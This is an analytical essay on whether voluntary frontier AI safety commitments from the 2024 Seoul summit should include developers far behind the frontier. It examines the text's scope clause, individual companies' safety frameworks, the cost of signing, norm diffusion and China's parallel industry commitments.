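# Should voluntary frontier AI safety commitments include developers far behind the frontier?

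## The commitments and the companies that signed them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies about severe risks from their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies had signed by then, and four more joined in February 2025. Each company promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks.

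Some of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments trained models at the frontier, which is set by the most advanced general-purpose models at a given time and moves as models improve. Others, such as Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada, were lagging developers, meaning that their general-purpose models were clearly less capable than the best at the time. People disagree about whether having lagging developers sign does any good, and much of the disagreement depends on exactly what they signed.

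### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Safety frameworks are older than the Seoul summit. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, traces the Seoul commitments to these three companies' frameworks. The smaller signatories therefore promised to write frameworks of a kind that the leading companies had first designed for themselves.

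METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) sets out the parts that most frameworks share. The central part is a set of capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stated safeguards once a model reaches them. The thresholds usually cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Most frameworks also include tests of how close a model is to the thresholds, security against theft, limits on how customers can use the model, and conditions under which the company will stop releasing or developing it. Most also specify who inside the company is responsible and how the company will update the framework.

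A threshold and its safeguards together make an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or further development until it does. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a primer on these commitments in 2024, written by someone who had helped develop the idea and had urged companies to adopt it. Its example concerns the risk that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if its coaching could give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

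The company then promises to offer any model over that line only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model and undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. If the company cannot do both, it should not release the model or even keep it.

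The ideal test would mean letting people build weapons, so companies use easier substitutes, such as questions on biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, while one that does well needs harder and more expensive testing. Because the tests are rough, a company can leave a buffer by adding the safeguards when a model gets near the threshold.

Published thresholds are much like the Carnegie example. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, as METR quotes it, covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The threshold of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, covers a model that enables someone with only introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological weapon. The two thresholds are similar, although the companies are not close in capability. Because these thresholds depend on what a model can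 do, a developer with weaker models is further from reaching them, and until it gets near, the commitment requires little of it beyond testing.

Not every framework is this specific. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, want more than thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) look for a measurable indicator of risk paired with a measurable indicator of control, plus an argument that meeting the control indicator keeps the remaining risk tolerable. They found that most companies instead use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions such as pausing development. This wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word.

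### What the signatories promised

The Seoul commitments are a short text, with an opening statement and eight numbered paragraphs under three headings. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces it.

Most of the substance is under the first heading, which covers managing risk. Companies will assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They will set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, check whether a model has crossed them, and monitor how close it is. They must explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations they would regard as intolerable. They will also describe their mitigations, including security for unreleased weights, and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Their strongest promise is "not to develop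 or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. They also commit to keep investing in their ability to do all this.

The second heading is accountability. Companies promise to keep the commitments above and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for doing so. The third is transparency. Companies will report publicly on how they implement the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors, including their home governments. They will also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks. On a literal reading, a company could meet this last commitment by writing that no outsiders take part.

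The opening statement adds a list of existing good practices, including testing by internal and external attackers (red-teaming), protection against insider threats, rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and tools that help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. It also sets the only hard deadline, which required each company to publish its framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

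Each company sets its own thresholds, and the text names no body to check compliance and no penalty for failure. It also has no entry test and no lighter version for smaller companies, so Samsung and OpenAI agreed to the same eight paragraphs. How much of the text applies to each of them differs, though, because the commitments cover only "frontier" models, a term defined in a footnote.

Legislators have since written safety frameworks into law. Stelling and colleagues cite two examples. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California's SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for large frontier developers that violate their own frameworks. The Seoul commitments remain voluntary.

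### The twenty signatories

The original sixteen companies signed in May 2024. The UK government added four more to the list on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. These four appeared on the list shortly before the deadline for a framework.

The table sorts all twenty into companies at the frontier, or with the means to reach it, and lagging developers.

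| Company | Home country | Joined | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the frontier or with the means to reach it** | | | |
| Amazon | United States | May 2024 | Retail and cloud computing |
| Anthropic | United States | May 2024 | AI models |
| Google (with Google DeepMind) | United States | May 2024 | Search, cloud computing, AI models |
| Meta | United States | May 2024 | Social media, AI models |
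| Microsoft | United States | May 2024 | Software and cloud computing |
| NVIDIA | United States | February 2025 | Chips for AI |
| OpenAI | United States | May 2024 | AI models |
| xAI | United States | May 2024 | AI models |
| **Lagging** | | | |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | AI models |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | AI models for businesses |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | Technology group |
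| IBM | United States | May 2024 | Business software and services |
| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | AI models |
| Magic | United States | February 2025 | AI for writing software |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | AI models and chatbots |
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | AI models |
| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | Search and internet services |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | May 2024 | Electronics |
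| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | Research institute |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | China | May 2024 | AI models |

This sorting is a judgement, because no official list of lagging signatories exists and the governments that drew up the commitments never divided the companies this way. Some outside evidence supports it. Six of the eight companies in the upper group belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry association, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored companies on an earlier American set of promises, found that Forum members scored clearly higher than the other companies. In the lower group, the trade publication Tech Monitor described Mistral, Naver, the Technology Innovation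 Institute and Zhipu as "smaller AI players" on the day of the announcement.

Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA are hard to classify. All three train general-purpose models, but Amazon and Microsoft are better known for selling access to other companies' models through their clouds, and NVIDIA mainly makes chips. They are in the upper group because they have the money and computing power to build a leading model if they choose to. Someone who looked only at the models they have released could reasonably put them in the lower group. Counting them there would improve that group's record in any comparison, because all three have published frameworks.

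The twelve lagging companies also differ considerably from one another. Zhipu, MiniMax and Mistral mainly build general-purpose models, and Magic says it aims to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. For IBM and Samsung, models are one product among many. "Lagging" describes only where a company's models stand at a given time, not whether the company is trying to catch up or could.

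### What the organisers wanted from a wide list

All eight companies in the upper group are American, and every signatory from Asia, Europe, the Gulf or Canada is a lagging developer. If the organisers of the international summit in Seoul had admitted only companies at or near the frontier, every signatory would have been American.

The summit's hosts cared a good deal about having companies from many parts of the world. The UK government announced the commitments in a press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. In it, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it was a world first for so many leading companies from so many parts of the globe to agree to the same commitments, and that this set a precedent for global standards. His technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, spoke of "better representation across the globe". The South Korean science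 minister, Lee Jong-Ho, said that no single country or company could ensure AI safety alone, and that he expected the commitments to become best practice in the industry worldwide. The release also highlighted the inclusion of companies from both the United States and China. This mattered to the hosts because the Chinese government had declined to sign the summit's main declaration, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen.

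The organisers claimed breadth and a common standard. They did not say that some of the companies were well behind the frontier. The release described all sixteen as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", which overstated the importance of several of them.

The lagging companies gave different reasons for signing. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of a responsibility that comes with artificial general intelligence. Cohere's co-founder, Aidan Gomez, welcomed the industry's growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias, and wanted to give priority to the risks "most likely to create problems". The Technology Innovation Institute's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, restated the institute's commitment to open-source models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

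### The two positions

Supporters of wide membership say that signing spreads good practice to companies that would otherwise have no reason to adopt it, and prepares them for when their models become dangerous. The two host governments hold the first part of this view, as do several researchers quoted in the UK government's announcement. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese research centre on long-term AI, wanted companies and countries to share their experience of risk assessment so that they would not repeat one another's mistakes. The case for preparation is clearest in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers not yet at the frontier. Under it, they run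 cheap tests now and adopt full safeguards once a model does well enough on them, though METR offers the template as an illustration, not a recommendation. One reason to prepare, found in the Carnegie primer, is that any given capability gets cheaper to produce over time, which puts it within reach of more companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, also welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

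Critics say that wide membership dilutes the commitments, that it rewards companies for paperwork, and that a lagging developer's framework will never be triggered. Most of the published criticism, however, concerns voluntary frameworks in general rather than the lagging signatories in particular. Stelling and colleagues consider current frameworks more useful for a company's internal work on risk than for holding it to account, and they warn that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, describes even the fuller frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having "weak teeth". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that did not keep the promise to publish. The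 Carnegie primer partly supports the criticism that some frameworks will never be triggered, noting that people who expect a dangerous capability to arrive very late or not at all may expect an if-then commitment to amount to little beyond running tests.

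## What signing obliges a lagging developer to do, and what it costs

The Seoul commitments cover only some of a company's models, and for many lagging developers they may cover none. A footnote to the text, which AGORA reproduces, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under the footnote's next sentence, every mention of a model in the commitments refers only to frontier models. If Cohere or Naver trains a model clearly weaker than the best at the time, the commitments, read literally, would not require the company to assess the model's risks, check it against a threshold or protect its weights.

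### What remains when the commitments cover no model

A lagging signatory still has duties, mainly to publish a safety framework. A very strict reader could dispute even this, because the opening statement presents the framework as a way for companies to show that they have developed their frontier models responsibly, which a company without a frontier model cannot do. But the host governments named every company and gave them all the same deadline, so it is hard to believe they meant to excuse more than half of the original sixteen.

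The promises on accountability and transparency also remain, but they mostly require writing and organisation. A company could keep them without running any tests for dangerous capabilities.

The text gives no date for "the most advanced models", so which models it covers depends on the date a reader assumes. If the phrase means the best models at any given time, a company that always stays two years behind will never have a covered model. It could build a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon and still be outside the commitments, because better models exist elsewhere. This seems a serious flaw in a text about severe risks, since the weapon would be just as dangerous as one made with the best model's help. Capability thresholds, by contrast, depend on what a model can do and don't move when rivals improve.

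If the phrase instead means the best models of May 2024, when the companies signed, the commitments cover far more. By October 2026, any company less than about 28 months behind the frontier would have a covered model. That reading fits the purpose of the commitments better, though it is a less natural use of the word "frontier", and nothing in the text settles which reading is right. The text also includes no test for whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so each company decides for itself.

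### Two earlier scope clauses from the White House

The Biden administration had dealt with the same problem the year before, and changed its answer within two months. In July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments from several American companies. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) pointed out that month that this excluded every system no more capable than GPT-4. Even OpenAI had no obligations under these promises for the model it was already selling, and a company further back would have none until it built a model more powerful than all of its competitors' current ones.

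Eight more companies joined in September, among them Cohere, IBM and NVIDIA. The old clause would have covered few of their models, if any. The new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), set the threshold at "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", so a company had duties whenever it produced a model more advanced than its own previous best, however far it was behind other companies.

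| Commitments | Models they cover | Do they cover a lagging company's new best model? |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Those more powerful than the industry frontier | No, unless it overtakes every other company |
| White House, September 2023 | Those more powerful than the company's own best | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | No, unless it has caught up |

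The September text set fairly concrete duties. Before a major release of a covered model, the company had to have its own staff and outsiders attack the model to test whether it could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, was skilled at cyberattacks, or could copy itself. The company had to limit access to unreleased weights to employees whose jobs required it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. It had to offer rewards for reported flaws, or add its AI systems to an existing reward scheme. For each significant public release, it had to publish a report giving its safety test results and the model's main limitations.

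The White House also softened the text for the newcomers. In July, companies were to give significant attention to the whole list of dangers. In September, they were to do so "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the White House added a sentence to the introduction recognising that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role. The change was probably sensible, because once the commitments cover weak models, it would be wasteful to make a company search for weapons expertise in a model that is weak even at school biology. The drawback is that each company decides which dangers are relevant, and may do so before it has tested its model.

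The September clause also fails to cover the company's existing best model and any later model that is equally good but cheaper or easier to misuse. Still, a lagging company can apply the clause without knowing anything about its rivals, and it takes effect at the company's next flagship release. The Seoul drafters had more lagging companies on their list and chose wording much closer to July's.

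### What Naver wrote, and then rewrote

A lagging developer's obligations depend partly on its own framework, which can promise more than the Seoul text requires. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Seven of the eight frameworks from companies at the frontier or with the means to reach it have thresholds. The count includes only four lagging developers, and two of them, Magic and G42, have thresholds.

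Naver (2024) published its first framework in August 2024, less than three months after the summit. It dealt with two severe risks. One was loss of control, which Naver defined as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". The other was misuse, with biochemical weapons as the main example.

For loss of control, Naver sorted AI systems into three levels. It planned no regular evaluation for "hyper-scale" systems. It would evaluate frontier systems, meaning the most capable that exist or will exist within a few years, every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. It postponed any decision about "future AI". Naver suggested computing power as a rough measure of performance, but it did not specify which results would count as alarming or how it would respond to them. The plan therefore obliges a company to run regular evaluations of its frontier systems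 but not to act on the results.

It was also unclear whether Naver's own flagship counted as a frontier model. In a separate post that August, Naver (2024) called HyperCLOVA X "a frontier AI model" and, in the same sentence, the third hyper-scale generative model in the world. The first label would require a test every quarter and bring the model under the Seoul commitments, while the second would require no tests. Few people outside the company, however, would have ranked HyperCLOVA X with the best models of 2024.

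The part on misuse was stronger. Naver would classify any AI system it built by whether it was for general or special purposes and by how much it needed safety guardrails. It could release a general-purpose system with little need for guardrails and monitor it afterwards, but had to add more safeguards before releasing one with a high need. It would release a special-purpose system with a low need only to authorised users, and would not release one with a high need at all. These rules did not depend on how close a system was to the frontier, so they applied to Naver's models straight away. But Naver gave no way of measuring the need for guardrails. METR finds conditions for halting deployment in Naver's framework but none for halting development. Naver's is also the only one of the twelve frameworks in which METR finds no measures to secure model weights.

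In July 2026 Naver replaced this document with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which focuses more on services, such as search and shopping, than on models. Naver says it made the change because its products now combine several models, some from other companies, and the same model can carry different risks in different services. A South Korean law on AI also came into force in January 2026. The news outlet Edaily described the change as a move away from a single standard centred on performance.

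The new framework sorts risks by who could be harmed (users, other members of society, or the wider market for AI services) and by what they could lose (life and physical safety, economic value, or fair treatment). Naver then grades each service. If a service operates in an area the new law treats as high-impact and could do a lot of damage, Naver assesses it before launch and keeps evaluating it afterwards. Services with lower grades need safeguards suited to them.

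Naver's framework no longer includes loss of control as a category, the frontier level, the quarterly evaluations or the instruction not to deploy the riskiest systems, although Naver will still check whether each service meets its safety standards. A biological weapon would presumably count as a threat to life and physical safety, but the framework doesn't address it directly. The new document may well be more useful to a company that runs a search engine and a shopping site, but it has much less to do with the severe risks that were the subject in Seoul.

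### Cohere's bright line and Magic's conditions

Cohere, which sells models to businesses, openly rejected the usual kind of framework. The framework it published just before or around the Paris summit concentrated on malicious use and on harmful outputs in ordinary use (Cohere, 2025). Its table of examples lists four possible harms. A model that summarises job applications might discriminate, which Cohere rates as highly likely and highly severe. A model might write insecure code. Someone might use a model to produce sexual material about children or to write malware. Cohere considers these last two very serious but unlikely in a business setting, because employers control how staff use their systems.

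Cohere does not set thresholds for catastrophic risks because it considers the research immature. It argues that studies of biological risk look at access to information and ignore the other steps an attacker would need, and that they do not systematically compare language models with other tools such as the internet. The company therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". In its announcement, Cohere (2025) likewise stressed real-world risks and its customers' needs, while presenting the framework as part of its industry commitments.

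The objection has some force, especially for a company whose models were well behind. But a threshold prepares for a risk that nobody can observe yet, and waiting until it is observable removes most of the benefit. Cohere's substitute could also miss new dangers. The company considers a model safe to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" from its earlier models, which it calls its bright line. This standard would catch a model that had become more biased or easier to attack, but it would not obviously catch one that had become much better at virology, since that would count as an improvement. Each new model could therefore pass while being a little more dangerous than the last.

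Other parts of the Cohere framework apply at every major release. An independent firm tries to break into the software packages that contain the model, the company's own staff red-team it, and the chief scientist makes the final decision. When customers run the models on their own computers, Cohere cannot see that use and relies on the customers to monitor it.

Magic's framework is closest to what critics have in mind. The company makes AI for writing software. Its policy, as METR quotes it, names four dangers: cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, AI that can copy and sustain itself, and possibly help with biological weapons. For each, it sets thresholds of ability that would require strong safeguards. One threshold for cyberattacks is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Another is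 a model that would give a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure. The threshold for self-copying is a model that could support itself through cybercrime and spend the proceeds on more copies.

Magic calls these levels illustrative, and its commitments are conditional. The company promises to develop detailed tests "prior to deploying frontier coding models", which does not require it to finish them until it has such a model to deploy. It will adopt its stronger security measures "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in one of the four areas. It has to apply the safeguards on use only if the tests come out positive.

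The criticism that lagging developers write frameworks for models that will never reach the thresholds applies reasonably well to Magic's framework and to the quarterly evaluations in Naver's first one. It does not apply to Cohere's framework or Naver's current one, which have no capability thresholds. Both companies can apply these frameworks to every launch now, but they mostly address the ordinary risks of commercial software. For controlling severe risks, that is arguably worse than having a threshold no model has reached yet, because that threshold would take effect if the company caught up.

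### Why a cheap promise says little

The cost of signing depends mainly on how likely a company is to need the safeguards. Suppose it spends F on writing its framework and running tests, and a further C on safeguards if one of its models reaches a threshold. If the chance of reaching the threshold is p, the expected cost of keeping the promise is F + pC.

The following example is illustrative, and the figures are not estimates for any real company. F is $1 million and C is $40 million.

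| Company | Chance of reaching the threshold (p) | Expected cost of safeguards (pC) | Total expected cost (F + pC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the frontier | 0.6 | $24 million | $25 million |
| Behind but catching up | 0.3 | $12 million | $13 million |
| Far behind | 0.02 | $0.8 million | $1.8 million |

All three companies make the same promise, but the one far behind the frontier pays about a fourteenth as much as the leader. More than half of what it pays goes to paperwork and tests.

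This is why a lagging developer's signature reveals little to outsiders about its intentions. Suppose signing is worth $5 million to each company in publicity and access to governments. The lagging developer comes out $3.2 million ahead by signing, whether or not its managers care about severe risks. The leader's signature is more informative because the leader loses $20 million by signing. If it signs and means to keep its word, it must have some other reason to want the safeguards.

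The argument's weak point is its assumption that companies keep their promises. A careless company would expect to avoid paying for the safeguards by breaking its promise or rewriting its framework when the time came, and would face only the embarrassment and any penalty. If those cost $5 million, a careless leader's expected cost of signing is $1 million plus 0.6 times $5 million, or $4 million. That is less than the $5 million it gains, so it signs too. The Seoul commitments carry no penalty, and a single fine at California's $1 million maximum would barely change the result. Critics are right that a lagging developer's signature is weak evidence of good intentions, but a leading developer's may not be much stronger as long as a company loses little by breaking its promise.

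The scope clause lowers the expected cost of the promise further. If the frontier is taken to move as models improve, the Seoul text requires a company to pay for safeguards only if its model reaches the threshold while matching the best models in the world. A company might have a 30 percent chance of ever reaching the threshold but only a 2 percent chance of doing so while at the frontier. Its expected cost under the text is then $1.8 million, even though it may one day create the same danger as the company in the middle row.

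Supporters can reply that the low cost is a reason to ask companies to sign early. A company that would accept an expected cost of $1.8 million today might refuse, or demand weaker terms, once its models had improved and the cost had risen to $25 million. If governments care more about binding companies than about finding out which ones are sincere, the best time to ask is before a company knows that the commitment will be expensive.

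This is a good argument if the promise lasts. Naver dropped its frontier level and its quarterly evaluations within two years. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Naver did. An early promise, or a signature meant to show good faith, is worth having only if it is hard to abandon later. An early promise does give outsiders an older version to compare with the new one, which makes the promise a little harder to abandon.

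For some companies, C is far larger than the cost of better safeguards. The Technology Innovation Institute, for example, releases open-weight models, and METR points out that safeguards on use work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Such a developer could have to give up open release altogether if it reached a threshold. If that would cost it $400 million, then even at p = 0.02 the expected cost of an honest promise is $9 million, more than the $5 million that signing is worth in the example. So a signature from an open-weight developer might be more informative than one from a company like Cohere, if the developer had thought about what it was promising.

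### What the tests involve

F is the part of the cost that a lagging developer is certain to pay. Neither Naver's framework nor Cohere's gives a figure for F, but the kinds of test involved give some idea of its range.

The cheapest tests are public benchmarks, sets of questions or tasks that anyone can download. METR lists Cybench for hacking skills, LAB-Bench for biology, and MLE-bench and RE-Bench for AI research. A company needs engineers to set these up and computing power to run them. As another illustration, if two engineers who each cost $300,000 a year spend three months on a round of tests, their time costs $150,000. On a quarterly schedule like the one in Naver's first framework, the same work would cost $600,000 a year for as long as the company keeps training models. The single payment of $1 million in the earlier example would then be too low for any company that keeps its promise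 for several years.

Tests with people cost more. To assess Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons. If a company paid 60 people $50 an hour for 40 hours each, it would spend $120,000 on their wages, plus the cost of any biologists it paid to design the tasks and grade the results. xAI worked with an outside organisation, SecureBio, to develop its benchmark of dangerous questions on biology and chemistry. A mid-sized company without biologists on staff would probably need similar help.

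These sums would be trivial for Samsung or IBM. For a start-up they could mean one or two fewer researchers, a real but hardly prohibitive cost. METR's template for lagging developers would reduce the cost by putting the cheap tests first.

A developer that spends too little on testing can make its model look weaker than it is. Testers measure a model's abilities more accurately if they give it tools, try many ways of prompting it, and train it a little further on the task, which takes skilled staff and computing power. METR finds that seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to this fuller testing. Of those seven, only G42's comes from a lagging developer.

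## How signing could spread safety practice to more companies

Signing a commitment can change what a company does later, even if the signature reveals little about its intentions. The usual reason to expect this is norm diffusion, in which a practice spreads from early adopters to others through imitation, reputation, learning or pressure. If diffusion works, even a company that signs for publicity has to learn what a safety framework is, write one, and answer questions about it from people who take the subject seriously.

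### From early adopters to common practice

In 1998, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published the standard account of how norms spread. They wrote about states, using examples such as votes for women and the laws of war, and divided the life of a norm into three stages. First, a few committed people persuade some governments to adopt it. Once enough governments have done so, others follow quickly, often to look respectable to other states rather than because they have been persuaded. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of states, though they thought some states mattered far more than others.

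The Seoul commitments look like an attempt to move companies from the first stage to the second by agreement. Three of the original sixteen signatories had already published frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reports that another thirteen companies had signalled they would do so by February 2025.

A made-up example shows why the number of adopters might matter. Suppose ten companies are deciding whether to adopt safety frameworks. Three will do so whatever the others do. Two lagging developers will join if a government asks them and three others have already joined. Three larger companies will join once there are five adopters, and the last two once there are eight. All ten end up with frameworks if a government asks the lagging developers. If none does, only the first three adopt them, because the total never reaches the five that the larger companies are waiting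 for.

Real companies probably don't just count how many others have signed. A company that sells to banks watches its direct competitors, and OpenAI is unlikely to care much what Naver does. Finnemore and Sikkink similarly argued that a ban on a weapon achieves little without the states that make it. By that standard, frontier companies matter most. There may be regional exceptions, because a start-up in South Korea or the Gulf could well find Naver or G42 a closer model than Anthropic.

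Safety frameworks have not reached the last stage. In February 2026 Anthropic, the first company to publish one, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that Anthropic cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one company's pause does little good if its rivals carry on. If leading companies weaken their commitments, companies that imitate them may do the same.

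### How a practice reaches a new company

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, describes a similar sequence for companies in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit. Individual companies write their own policies, and governments and groups of companies then turn these into joint commitments. Practices that work become industry best practice. If too few companies follow them, or they prove too weak, legislators can make them binding and add requirements. Wildeford cites the precedent of aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through their trade associations before American regulators built on them.

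Published examples are the easiest way for a practice to reach a new company. A company starting on a framework today can read how nine others set a threshold for help with biological weapons. It can also start from METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a complete, public-domain example written for an imaginary frontier developer. METR based it mainly on the European Union's code of practice, whose drafters had drawn on companies' frameworks, so practices that began in a few companies are now available to any developer as a template.

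Companies can also get help from outside experts. METR worked with Anthropic on the first framework in 2023 and advised G42 on its framework about seventeen months later. Such experts may pass on know-how that published documents leave out, like which tests to run first.

Reputation gives companies a reason to use either kind of help. Wildeford argues that a company that signs knows the government and the public are watching, and that breaking its commitment can bring public anger or regulation. He acknowledges that this works only while people pay attention. After staff protests in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and it formally dropped the promise in early 2025. Lagging developers probably get less scrutiny than Google, so the threat to their reputation is likely even weaker.

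Governments and courts can then turn voluntary practice into a legal duty. Some governments have already done this with safety frameworks. The European Union's code of July 2025 calls for one, California passed SB 53 that September, and New York adopted a nearly identical law in December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds that companies' voluntary frameworks informed all three. As Wildeford's account would predict, the European drafters also added a clause, quoted by METR, that requires a company's scale of risk to include at least one level its model has not yet reached. The company therefore has to plan beyond its current model.

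Before any of these laws existed, Wildeford worried that AI would develop too fast for the usual path from voluntary practice to law. The first law came about two years after the first framework, compared with decades in his precedent, aviation, but models also improved a great deal in those two years.

It isn't clear that lagging developers contributed anything to these laws, which follow a model that the leading companies designed. Legislators could have copied that model even if nobody else had signed. Lagging developers could still provide evidence that smaller companies can afford the practice. If a government wanted to extend the duty to such companies, the experience of G42 or Naver would be more useful than Google's, provided they had run the tests and published what happened.

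The other legal route is a negligence suit, where the number of companies matters more. Wildeford draws on an argument by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that existing law can hold AI companies liable for some harms. Their examples include a company whose carelessly developed AI creates a damaging computer worm, and one that fails to take reasonable precautions against malicious use. Courts often decide what was reasonable by looking at what similar companies do. A practice has to be common to count, though it need not be universal.

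If Cohere, Naver and G42 all tested their models for help with biological weapons, a similar company sued for not doing so would find it harder to call the precaution unusual. A frontier company's example is less useful, because the defendant can reply that it has far fewer resources than Google. But if most lagging developers publish a framework and test very little, a careless company can point out that it did the same. Courts can still find a whole industry careless, but such cases are harder to win.

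### China's commitments of December 2024

The best-known possible example of the Seoul commitments spreading safety practice to more companies is in China. In December 2024, seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). China's industry ministry guides the alliance, and a think tank under the ministry announced the commitments. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, ByteDance's cloud arm and two state-owned telecoms groups. Zhipu, which had already signed at Seoul, also signed. So did MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined the Seoul commitments about two months later.

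The six Chinese commitments have much in common with the Seoul ones. Companies will name someone responsible for safety, have specialists attack their models before release, tell the public about the models' abilities and limitations, and research the risks of newer systems.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | AI models in general, with extra attention to large ones |
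| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with an explanation of how the company chose them | "Realistic safety risk baselines", which the text does not define |
| If the company cannot control the risk | It will not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent |
| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Disclosure of safety measures, with no deadline |
| Security | Mainly protection against insiders and theft of weights | Also protection of training data and users' data, and plans for responding to incidents |
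| Open-source models | No separate clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |

The Chinese commitments lack the if-then part that is central to the Seoul text, and they don't mention biological weapons. For large models, they prioritise testing how well the models understand, reason and perform in areas such as education, healthcare, finance and law. But the Chinese text has no scope clause exempting companies behind the frontier, so even a weak developer that signed it has to test its next model.

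Scott Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, pointing to their similar commitments and sometimes identical language. He also sees a pattern of the Chinese government launching a domestic version of an idea shortly before joining an international one. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first summit in the series. He says an idea with visibly Chinese roots has more lasting legitimacy in China.

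Singer thinks the government left out red lines because it wanted to promote AI for economic growth and feared looking heavy-handed after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. He still takes the commitments seriously, partly because of the ministry behind them. The alliance's working groups drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and he says their recommendations became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If so, China followed the path Wildeford describes, from voluntary practice to law, under a different political system.

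In late January 2025, Singer suggested that more Chinese companies might sign the Seoul commitments in Paris. Ten days later, MLex reported the new signatories. Singer was partly right, since MiniMax and 01.AI joined but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not.

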